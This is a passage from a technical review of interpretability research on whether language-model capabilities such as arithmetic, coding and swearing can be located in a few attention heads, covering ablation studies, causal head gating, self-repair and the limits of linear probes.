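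Bair and colleagues wrote their own tests for swearing and rhyming. The swearing test has 12 prompts, such as a request for words that a parent should keep from a child, and counts the profanities in the replies. Without five of its heads, Llama-3.1-8B produced 80% fewer profanities. In the other models the drop ranged from 22% to 73%, and for some it varied by 25 to 30 points between runs. Because the test only counts words, a model that had started to refuse such requests would score the same as one that had lost the ability to swear. On 113 rhyming prompts, the models' scores fell by 17 to 33 points. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, however, no search method found heads with a large effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

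Bair and colleagues conclude from these results that larger models are more strongly localised. The figures for mathematics support this only in part. The largest Llama loses more points than the smallest, but its intact score is also higher. Five heads account for 69% of the intact score in the smallest Llama, 62% in the middle one and 52% in the largest, and the Qwen models show no trend. Five heads are also about 1% of the heads in a small model and 0.5% in a larger one.

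### Two reliable heads and several doubtful ones

Much of the effect on mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B comes from two heads, L16H21 and L15H13 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). Removing just these two lowers the model's GSM8K score by 35 points. Bair and colleagues removed five to allow for errors in the search, and found that removing more had little further effect.

Those errors are considerable. When Bair and colleagues compared their method's top five heads with the top five found by removing each head in turn, only a third matched after 100 tests, and just over half after 300. The method identified only half of the top two heads after 100 tests. They argue that mismatches in the top five are to be expected if only two heads matter much, because the remaining places on the list are then close to a tie.

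Their lists support this explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B they ran four versions of the search, two that remove heads one at a time and two based on compressed sensing. All four returned L16H21 and L15H13 for GSM8K. The four versions agreed on only one head for code (L24H31), one for swearing (L11H2) and one for rhyming (L0H29). Most of the other heads changed from one version to the next, so it would be premature to call them coding heads or rhyming heads. The five Arithmetic heads in Llama-3.2-1B may also be fewer than five separate parts, because three of them are neighbours in the same layer and share some of their weights.

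Two methods can also disagree about which components matter. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two automated methods to select the components that matter for each of six tasks. The two methods' selections for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, whereas one method's selections for two different tasks shared 56%.

The number of heads also depends on the criterion. Ma and colleagues counted 59 calculation heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The count may be this high because a classifier can use a head even if the model's answer does not depend on it.

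### Heads that fetch numbers

Ablation measures what happens when a head is missing, but not what the head was computing. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* acknowledges this limit in its own experiments. Other researchers had already described what the two main mathematics heads compute.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama-3-8B completes arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They recorded the output of each head and feed-forward block on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and pasted these outputs one at a time into the model's run on the original problem. If a pasted output made the original answer less likely and the other problem's answer more likely, the component carried information about the problem. Very few heads had much effect, and three of them mattered for all four operations. At the last position in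 the text, L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second and L2H2 to the operation sign. Each copies information from there to the last position.

Bair and colleagues found two of these three heads, L16H21 and L15H13, by scoring word problems, without looking at attention. The third, L2H2, appears in none of the top-five lists for mathematics. Five heads drawn at random from 1,024 would include two of the three less than once in 10,000 draws. Bair and colleagues describe the earlier work as a study of Llama-3.1-8B, but that work used the previous version, so the two heads apparently kept their roles from one version to the next.

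Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found the same heads in Llama-3-8B by a third method. They restricted the flow of information between positions until sums of three numbers began to fail. Under these restrictions, the last position needed to read from the numbers in only two layers, 15 and 16. Those layers have 64 heads, and the model still got 95.5% of the sums right with 59 of them removed. Of the remaining five, L16H21 reads the first number, L15H13 the second and L15H3 the third.

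The model computes the answer after these heads have acted. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) zeroed all attention from a chosen layer to the end of Llama-3-8B. When the zeroing began just after the layer that contains L16H21, the model still solved at least 99.9% of the three-digit additions it normally gets right. When it began one layer earlier, removing L16H21 and the other heads in its layer, the model solved almost none. Nikankin and colleagues traced the remaining computation to the feed-forward blocks, where about 200 units in each block carry out most of it. Each unit follows a rough rule. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Many such rules together single out the answer.

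This is a good explanation of why removing two heads does so much damage, since the later blocks can't add numbers that never reach them. It also suggests a more modest description of the heads, as fetching numbers. A model that cannot fetch numbers will fail at word problems however well it reasons about them. In the terms of the first section, the heads have a *role* that the capability depends on, but that role is only part of the capability. The stripped-down network of Mamidanna and colleagues illustrates the difference between the two. It handled sums written in plain words, such as "The sum of 3 and 4 is", almost perfectly, but got only 0.5% right when the same kind of sum was about John's and Jane's cookies. The full model got 99.8% of those right.

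The mechanism also clarifies why the heads were not sufficient when Bair and colleagues switched off most of the others. Nikankin and colleagues kept every feed-forward block and only six heads, and preserved about 97% of the model's preference for the right answer in addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90%. A few heads can therefore be enough for bare arithmetic if the components that do the calculation remain in place. The two results differ because GSM8K requires much more than arithmetic, and because Nikankin and colleagues did not set the remaining heads to zero.

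### Zero or the average

Zeroing a head's output puts later layers in a state that did not occur in training, which alone may make them fail. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing even a head that is irrelevant to a task can disturb later components that the task needs. Mean ablation, the averaging method of Wang and colleagues, avoids much of this problem because it removes only the variation between inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several other replacements, including the head's output on an unrelated input and a constant chosen by optimisation.

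Bair and colleagues zeroed outputs throughout, but checked their main result in Llama-3.1-8B with averages:

| Five maths heads set to | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on Arithmetic | Loss on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40.6 | 60.2 | 1.0 |
| Their average | 36.3 | 55.4 | 1.0 |

About nine-tenths of the damage remains, so most of the loss comes from missing information about the problem, as one would expect of heads that fetch numbers. But the check covers only one model and one capability, and not, for example, the complete loss of coding ability in Qwen-2.5-14B.

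The choice of replacement matters even more when an experimenter switches off most of a model. Mamidanna and colleagues replaced the early layers' output at each position with an average over other sums that had the same token in that position. This kept general facts, such as that the text is a sum of three numbers, but removed the specific values of the other numbers. They also tried four cruder replacements, including averages over random text, and the network got nothing right with any of them. If they had used only those four, they would have concluded that a few heads and two layers of communication could not be enough.

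### Universal heads

Removing some heads damages nearly every capability. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads, and found between one and four in each of the Llama models and in two of the three Qwen models. Most are among the last heads of the first or second layer. Llama-3.1-8B has three: L0H31, L1H29 and L1H31.

Without L1H29, the model repeats itself. On GSM8K it often gets stuck on one sentence of its reasoning, and on MBPP it writes the same function, a test for prime numbers, whatever the exercise asks for. Calling these heads "universal" is a slight exaggeration, because removing L1H31 takes 77 points off GSM8K and 48 off HellaSwag, but only 0.2 off MMLU.

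Universal heads complicate the claim that capabilities are separate. The search sometimes returned them, and Bair and colleagues filtered them out before reporting on task-specific heads. Some of the contrast between "large effect here" and "little effect elsewhere" is therefore a product of the filter. The line between universal and task-specific heads is also not sharp. Qwen-2.5-14B loses 1.9 points on the general benchmarks without its universal head and 2.2 without the five heads that count as specific to code. Similarly, Qwen-2.5-7B had the largest loss in mathematics, and four of its five mathematics heads are in the first two layers, where universal heads tend to be.

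The general benchmarks could also miss some kinds of damage because they are multiple choice, whereas GSM8K, MBPP, swearing and rhyming all require the model to write. A head that supports fluent writing might therefore look specific to any one of these four tasks. This is unlikely to explain the mathematics results in the two larger Llama models, because Arithmetic is also multiple choice and its scores collapsed too.

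The universal heads may be important because of the *attention sink*, the tendency of many heads to give most of their attention to the start of the text. A head can in effect switch itself off by attending to a position with no useful content. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, found that about 94% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B give the first position more than 0.3 of their attention weight. They also traced how Llama models build the sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output does not blend several tokens and points in a fairly constant direction. Feed-forward blocks amplify this signal, and after just two layers the first position holds a very large vector that is nearly the same for every text. Damage to those two layers could spoil a reference point that almost every later head uses. Mamidanna and colleagues report that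 blocking attention to the start marker severely impaired the model's arithmetic.

L0H31, the head that attends almost only to the start marker, fits this account. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) had already identified it as the clearest sink in the first layer of the model's base version. But removing it does the least damage of the three universal heads, and there is no comparable evidence for the other two. Being a sink is also not enough to make a head important. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing single heads with high sink scores barely changes the MMLU results of Llama-3.1-8B. Probably only the heads that help to create the sink are critical, while any single head that uses it is expendable.

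Li and Subramani's results raise a broader doubt about whether components are specific to tasks. They studied five models and selected whole feed-forward blocks as well as heads. Removing the components selected for one task hurt that task only slightly more than removing those selected for another, by an average of 0.7 points with one selection method and 5.4 with the other. This does not contradict the results of Bair and colleagues, who left the feed-forward blocks intact. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were feed-forward blocks, and one of the three shared heads was an attention sink.

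Li and Subramani also removed only the components that one task used and another did not. For most tasks, removing them harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task that used them. The exception was addition, where removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Bair and colleagues' best evidence also comes from arithmetic, so arithmetic may be unusually easy to localise.

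## The case that capabilities are spread over interacting heads

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) found far more heads that help with mathematics. In four of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, more than half of all heads helped. One of the four is the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing five heads from the instruction-tuned version of that model cuts its GSM8K score by about half.

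Nam and colleagues also repeated their procedure ten times and got a partly different list of heads each time. They conclude that a head has no fixed role, because its effect depends on which other heads are active, and that several sets of heads with little overlap can each perform the same task. If so, a list of "mathematics heads" is only one of several sets that can do mathematics.

### One gate per head, fitted twice

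The method multiplies each head's output by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the head alone, and a gate of 0 ablates it. The model's own weights stay frozen while an optimiser adjusts all the gates together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, g) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(g_h)$$

The first term falls as the model, with these gates, assigns a higher probability to the reference answer $y$ to question $x$. If a head has no effect on the answers, changing its gate does not change the first term, so the second term determines the gate's value. The function $\sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the sigmoid, rises with the gate, and its size is limited so that it does not outweigh the first term.

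A preliminary fit with $\lambda = 0$ provides a common starting point. From there Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice. A positive $\lambda$ rewards open gates and so puts pressure on the optimiser to keep heads, which gives the values $g^+$. A negative $\lambda$ puts pressure on it to drop heads, which gives $g^-$. A head that helps keeps a high gate in both fits, and a head that does harm gets a low gate in both. A head that doesn't matter simply goes the way of the pressure. Each head gets three scores:

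$$\text{facilitation} = g^-, \qquad \text{interference} = 1 - g^+, \qquad \text{irrelevance} = g^+ (1 - g^-)$$

(One passage of the paper swaps the two gates in the last formula. That must be a slip, because the score would then be high only for a head that the optimiser dropped under pressure to keep it and kept under pressure to drop it.) With invented gate values, the scores work out like this:

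| Invented head | $g^+$ | $g^-$ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Does harm | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Doesn't matter | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

To check the scores, Nam and colleagues opened and closed the gates of the top-scoring heads and compared the probability of the reference text. Closing the gates lowered the probability for facilitating heads, hardly changed it for irrelevant heads, and raised it for interfering heads. The scores are therefore causal, unlike a probe's accuracy. Fitting the gates takes only minutes. Ren, Li and colleagues have since used the same gates to look for heads behind confident errors (*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, 2026).

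### Ten runs, ten lists

The three tasks were worked mathematics problems, syntax questions and commonsense questions. A head counts as facilitating if its score is at least 0.5. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Task | Facilitating heads, overall | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 18–38% | 74–81% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 3–19% | 57–75% |
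| Syntax | 25.6% | about 1% | 68–73% |

Across all the tasks, 84% of heads count as facilitating or interfering in at least one run.

If every run had selected the same heads for syntax, the last two columns of the table would both show about 26%, whereas random selection would give 0% and 95%. The real figures, about 1% and 70%, are much closer to random selection. Some of this variation may be noise, because a head with a weak effect could end up on either side of 0.5, but noise would have to be very strong to produce all of it. Each run under pressure to drop heads ended with a set that still predicted the answers, which suggests that many different sets suffice for syntax.

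The heads selected for mathematics overlap more between runs than those selected for syntax. Random selection would leave only 0.2% of heads facilitating in all ten runs, but the actual share is about a hundred times that or more, which in Llama-3.1-8B means 259 heads. On average, about half of the heads selected for mathematics in one run are selected in all ten. Nam and colleagues themselves call the circuitry for mathematics more rigid and consistent. Their general conclusion about low-overlap sets therefore fits syntax well but fits mathematics, the capability most in dispute, rather poorly.

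A further experiment suggests that heads' roles can be fairly stable. Nam and colleagues took six small word tasks, such as giving the plural of a noun, and presented each one through either ten examples or an instruction. They fitted gates on five of the tasks to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fail with one format and succeed with the other, then tested these gates on the sixth. Gates that blocked instructions cut accuracy on plurals from 98% to 0% with an instruction, but only to 92% with examples. These gates had never been fitted to plurals, so some heads must play a similar role for instructions in general. Gates that blocked examples were less selective, also cutting accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

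### More than half the heads, or five

The two counts for mathematics conflict less than they seem to, because Nam and colleagues score the probability of every token in a reference solution, whereas Bair and colleagues score whether the final answer is right. Suppose a solution is 200 tokens long and closing one head makes each token 1% less likely. The log-probability of the whole solution then falls by about 2, which the optimiser can easily detect, but the model will nearly always write the same answer as before.

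Nam and colleagues also used different data, OpenMathInstruct-2, a large set of problems with written-out solutions. They point out that reproducing the solutions requires English comprehension, step-by-step reasoning and knowledge of the typesetting language LaTeX as well as mathematics, so a head that helps to typeset fractions would count as facilitating.

Most of the gap probably comes from what counts as involved. Bair and colleagues picked the five heads with the largest effects and left out heads that matter for everything. A facilitation score says little about the size of an effect, as a simplified calculation shows. Let $b$ be the rise in the loss when a head is removed, and suppose the loss rises in proportion as the gate closes. Under pressure to drop heads, the gate can settle only where the head's benefit balances the pressure:

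$$b\, g(1-g) = |\lambda|$$

Since $g(1-g)$ is never more than ¼, the two cannot balance unless $b$ is at least $4|\lambda|$. The gate closes if $b$ is below that threshold, but can settle above one half if $b$ is higher. A head at ten times the threshold gets a gate of 0.97, and one at a thousand times gets a gate only slightly higher. The 52.6% is therefore the share of heads whose effect exceeds a chosen minimum, and a stronger pressure would have given a smaller share.

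Two heads could therefore fetch the numbers in a problem while several hundred others each make the written solution slightly more likely. Those two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, are probably among the 259 that facilitate mathematics in every run, and this would be easy to check.

### Several sufficient sets

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues deliberately searched for alternative sets of connections between components that could complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 of these connections, and they trained an on/off switch for each one. After finding a set that could do the task with all the other connections off, they searched again, with a penalty for reusing any connection from the first set.

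The two sets have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each produced the right name every time. They share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in either set. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. After 20 searches, only 11 connections were in every set. On eight other test tasks, pairs of sets overlapped by 5 to 11%. The researchers argue that these alternatives are all active in the normal model, unlike backups, which become active only after damage.

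That conclusion goes further than the evidence. An optimiser with 32,500 switches can assemble a circuit that solves the task in a way the intact model doesn't. The smallest circuit in the paper is probably an example. Its three connections run from the input through the first feed-forward block and the head L10H7 to the output, and it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. In the intact model, L10H7 is one of two heads that make the right name less likely, as McDougall and colleagues (2023) describe in *Copy Suppression*. The three-connection circuit gives the head no information about where to attend, so it presumably attends to all words equally and suppresses each name once per appearance. John appears twice and Mary once, so John would be suppressed more and the circuit would pick Mary. The circuit is sufficient for the task, but it hardly explains how GPT-2 completes the sentence.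 The gates of Nam and colleagues leave less room for such circuits, since there is only one per head.

Sets of heads that look different may also do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, a search run on varied inputs found circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function. Low overlap between two sets is therefore weak evidence that they use different mechanisms.

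Still, studies of other kinds of network also support the finding that sufficient sets need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, could list every candidate circuit in very small networks. They counted 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers, with three units each, of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative sets were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

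### Compensation after ablation

After an ablation, later components often compensate for part of the damage, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do for its name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the three name movers and eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each head alone, so the additivity assumption behind compressed sensing fails here.

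Finding backups takes a second ablation. For a set $S$ of heads that is already known to matter, Gong and colleagues score every other head $u$ by how much its importance grows when $S$ is gone:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ when } S \text{ is off} \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ when } S \text{ is on}$$

This score ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head on the usual single-head measurements. Removing other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

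Much of the compensation for a removed head looks like a side effect rather than the work of spare copies of a capability. *The Hydra Effect* reports compensation even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have encouraged spares. Some of the compensation comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so everything left in it has a larger effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* puts this contribution at roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but warns that the figure is imprecise. Compensation also comes from components that normally counteract a head's output and have less to counteract when the head is removed. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 and the other suppressing head account for 39% of the compensation for the name movers.

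Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this last mechanism is the general one. They asked four models whether simple statements were true and varied the signal from the neurons that matter most for the verdict. A dose of $d = 1$ is the normal signal, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the signal that belongs to the opposite verdict. In 68 of the 81 later components they tested, the contribution to the verdict depended on the dose along a straight line:

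$$E(d) = \text{own} + \gamma d$$

In 52 of these the slope $\gamma$ was negative, so the component pushed against the main signal. For example, a component with an own contribution of 2 and a slope of −2 contributes 2 − 2 = 0 in the intact model and 2 when the signal is removed. An ordinary ablation compares only two doses of the signal, so it would make this component look like a backup that switches on when the signal is lost, although the component follows the same rule at every dose. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, compensation is evidence that components interact, but not that the capability is also located elsewhere.

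Compensation also seems to shrink as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they switched off enough name-retrieving heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) The model with 410 million parameters made up the whole loss and ended 0.05 logits above where it began, while the model with 12 billion ended 0.38 below. Suppressing heads account for much of the difference. They normally take away about a quarter of the smaller model's margin but only 5% of the larger one's, so the larger model has less suppression to remove. The study covers one narrow task, but if the pattern holds more widely, ablation understates a head's importance less in large models than in GPT-2 small,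 where researchers first studied compensation.

### Heads with several functions

A single head can also do several unrelated things. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a second network to break each attention layer's output into many separate directions, only a few of which are active at a time. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they read examples of the ten directions that the head contributes to most. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

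Kissane and colleagues confirmed one case by ablation. Head L10H2 copies digits from earlier in the text and also helps to complete web addresses, and removing it harmed both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer. The overall figure of 90% is less certain because it depends on human judgement about which patterns are related, and the team notes that it may have missed a common theme in some heads.

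One function can also be spread over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced each attention layer with thousands of much simpler heads that can each write in only one direction, and trained these to reproduce the original layer's output. About 25% of the simpler heads were spread over several original heads. In Pythia-160M, one that predicts "you" when an earlier phrase repeats was split almost equally between heads L5H0 and L5H7. The other three-quarters presumably each belong mostly to one original head, so heads are a reasonable but imperfect unit of analysis.

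The same method shows in more detail how Llama-3.1-8B fetches numbers. For "36+62=", three units carry the first number to the end of the text. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. A head that "attends to the first number" may therefore contain several smaller operations, or share them with neighbouring heads.

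Analysing smaller parts of a model does not automatically match each capability to a fixed, separate set of parts. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole components overlapped heavily between tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but changed from one example of it to the next.

A head can also affect many capabilities while doing only one thing. In the two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found single heads whose removal cut scores on MMLU and on a test of hazardous knowledge to the 25% expected from guessing, without affecting other general benchmarks. Both tests use multiple-choice questions about knowledge, and the heads probably help the model handle that format. Counting the datasets that such a head matters for would make it appear to have a broad role across biology, chemistry and law.

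### A few points of dependence

Defenders of localisation can accept nearly all of this. A computation may involve hundreds of interacting parts and still fail when one of a few stops working. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments on true/false verdicts, dozens of components respond to the main signal, but one or two neurons per model account for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* similarly argues that a few components matter so much more than the rest that they would still rank highest even if compensation caused their effects to be greatly underestimated.

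Interactions may also matter less for finding these components than for explaining what they do. Bair and colleagues compared their search, which ignores interactions, with ProxySPEX, a method that estimates them. Removing the top five heads found by their search lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 41.1 points, and removing the top five found by ProxySPEX lowered it by 41.9. The comparison was not demanding, because they ran ProxySPEX on only three layers and with a tenth of the tests its developers used.

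This reply is strongest for mathematics, where both sides have found a stable core. It is weaker for code in the Llama models and for hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, where ablating a few heads did much less damage. Those capabilities may have no critical heads, or they may depend on groups of heads in which some can compensate when others are removed. A search that adds up individual effects would tend to miss such groups.

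## Does a probe's accuracy show what a head does?

Probes work on each head's output separately, so they can detect heads that back each other up, such as A and B in the toy model, and they also pick out head C, whose output no later component uses. Whether the heads studied by Zhao and colleagues are more like A or C depends on what their probes learned to detect and whether the model uses that information.

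### What the probes learned to detect

Each probe separates right answers from wrong ones within one subject, so it can't learn what distinguishes that subject from others. The probe for mathematical reasoning learns whatever distinguishes the right solutions in its dataset from the wrong ones. This could be the result of a calculation that the model carried out while reading the solution, or only a sign that the solution is plausible.

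In one example from the reading-comprehension data, the passage describes a flood and the question is what Nancy tried to do before she fell over. The right answer is that she tried to protect her cows from drowning, and the wrong one is that she tried to run away from the flooded farm. A simple check would be to retrain the probe without the passage. If it still did well, it would be detecting plausible answers rather than comprehension. The data for scientific reasoning, ScienceQA, includes a question about which figure of speech opens the *Iliad*, so the heads for "scientific reasoning" are heads for whatever ScienceQA contains.

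Style is a more serious worry in two of the datasets. In Zhao and colleagues' mathematical example, the right solution starts with the length of a street and works towards the answer. The wrong solution, written by GPT-4, starts with the answer, followed by the heading "Process". In their legal example, the right reply discusses patients' rights in Kentucky, while the wrong one opens with "I'm sorry to hear about the difficult situation you are facing". A probe could tell right from wrong in these examples without using any mathematics or law. These are only one pair from each dataset, and the rest may differ, but it would have been safer if the same writer had produced both versions in the same format.

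The five datasets also differ in form. One has worked solutions, one has free text and the others mostly have short options. These differences may explain some of the low overlap between the five sets of heads, which makes the low overlap weaker evidence than it looked that heads correspond to particular capabilities.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how the source of the data can mislead. The researchers tested Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction, one for induction and one for abduction (inference to the best explanation). A probe on the residual stream identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from its own benchmark, so a probe that only recognised the benchmark would have done equally well. When the researchers subtracted everything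 in the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing.

This last step does not prove the claim in the paper's title. Each type of reasoning corresponds to exactly one benchmark, so subtracting the differences between benchmarks also removes the differences between types of reasoning. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning. The steering experiment in the same paper is better evidence, because pushing the activations from one type of reasoning towards another had no significantly greater effect than pushing them in random directions.

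### How high luck could reach

A probe that scores 70% is detecting real information, since the best of 1,024 uninformative heads would reach only about 55% by luck on the smallest validation set. With 890 examples in that set, a guessing probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{890}$, or 1.7 percentage points, and the best of 1,024 independent guessers typically scores about 3.2 standard deviations above 50%. The heads are not independent, which would lower the figure slightly. Zhao and colleagues also use the same validation set to choose the best head and to report its accuracy. This inflates the result by no more than about 5 points, the effect expected if all the heads were equally good.

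The balance of right and wrong answers matters more. The description of the data suggests one wrong answer per question, but Zhao and colleagues do not give the proportions. If there were two wrong answers for every right one, a probe could score 67% by labelling every answer as wrong, and an accuracy of 70% would be unimpressive.

### Control tasks

The standard check on a probe comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were concerned that a probe might learn a task by itself, with the model supplying little more than the identity of each word. Their main example was labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, with 45 possible labels, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be a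 verb. Since these labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
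| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes look equally good on the real task, but the large neural networks could have memorised most of it. Hewitt and Liang also found that accuracy and selectivity can rank parts of a model differently. ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second but 5.4 points less selective. A control might therefore change which heads score highest in a ranking like the one Zhao and colleagues use.

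Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74% on random word labels and 94% on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a model's activations contain no information about random labels. That assumption fails here because the labels depend on the word, and activations contain information about the word. Barez and colleagues still recommended control tasks as a baseline in 2026.

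Random labels would be too easy a test for the probes of Zhao and colleagues. Their probes are linear, with one weight for each of the 128 numbers in a head's output, and the validation examples are new, so memorising would help little. A useful control would target the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when pasted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning produce the right answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, so they had learned more than position. The equivalent for MathQA would be to shuffle the labels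 among solutions by the same writer.

Even a perfect result on a control task would not show what a head does. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes on a task about odd and even counts stayed at 50% accuracy, while the real probes reached nearly 100%. This establishes that the activations contain the information, but a head like C in the toy model would give the same result.

### When models don't use what probes find

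Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a model uses the same features as an accurate probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer falsely when asked whether simple statements were true. An existing probe on layer 20 could still tell the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that Kissane and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, split the activations at that layer into 16,384 features. The researchers ranked the features in two ways. For the first ranking they measured how well a feature's direction $d_i$ lines up with the probe's weights $w$:

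$$c_i = w \cdot d_i$$

For the second they measured how sensitive the model's own choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in the feature.

The two rankings had only 2 of their top 16 features in common, and 22 of their top 200. That is far more than chance, but it still leaves most of the features on each list off the other. Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

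| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18% |
| 16 features that rank high on both lists | 12% |
| The 16 features best aligned with the probe | 7% |
| 16 random features | 1% |

With 54 shared features the figure rose to 27%, whereas features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%. Removing those probe-only features changed the *probe's* verdict much more than removing the shared ones did. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed, with 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

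As the top row of the table shows, removing the probe's direction flipped nearly a fifth of the answers, so the probe had found a direction that the model uses. But the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features within that direction affected the answers. Combining the weights with each feature's activity gave a much better guide. The experiment covers one model and one layer, and it concerns features of the residual stream rather than heads.

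Tiwari and colleagues also found that the weights in logistic regression, the type of probe that Zhao and colleagues use, can change greatly while accuracy stays stable. When they varied the penalty on large weights, accuracy stayed at 98% or above, but the 30 features with the largest weights were almost completely different at the two extremes.

Huang and Chang (2025) found the opposite mismatch in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, where a model uses information that a probe can barely detect. They trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes on a white background. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, which it treats much like tokens, and takes its answer from one extra summary token. They pasted activations from a two-object image into the model's run on a one-object image, and trained probes to read the count from the same positions.

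| Position | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does pasting change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object | Middle | Only weakly | Yes |
| Patch with an object | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token | Final | Yes | Yes |

The first row is surprising because the pasted patch showed an object that was present in both images. It should have made no difference, but the model's answer changed from one to two. The patch must have held some information about the total that was too weak, or too mixed with other information, for a linear probe to read accurately. The second row is easier to explain. The answer comes from the summary token, so a count that reaches the patches after the last useful transfer to that token can't affect the answer.

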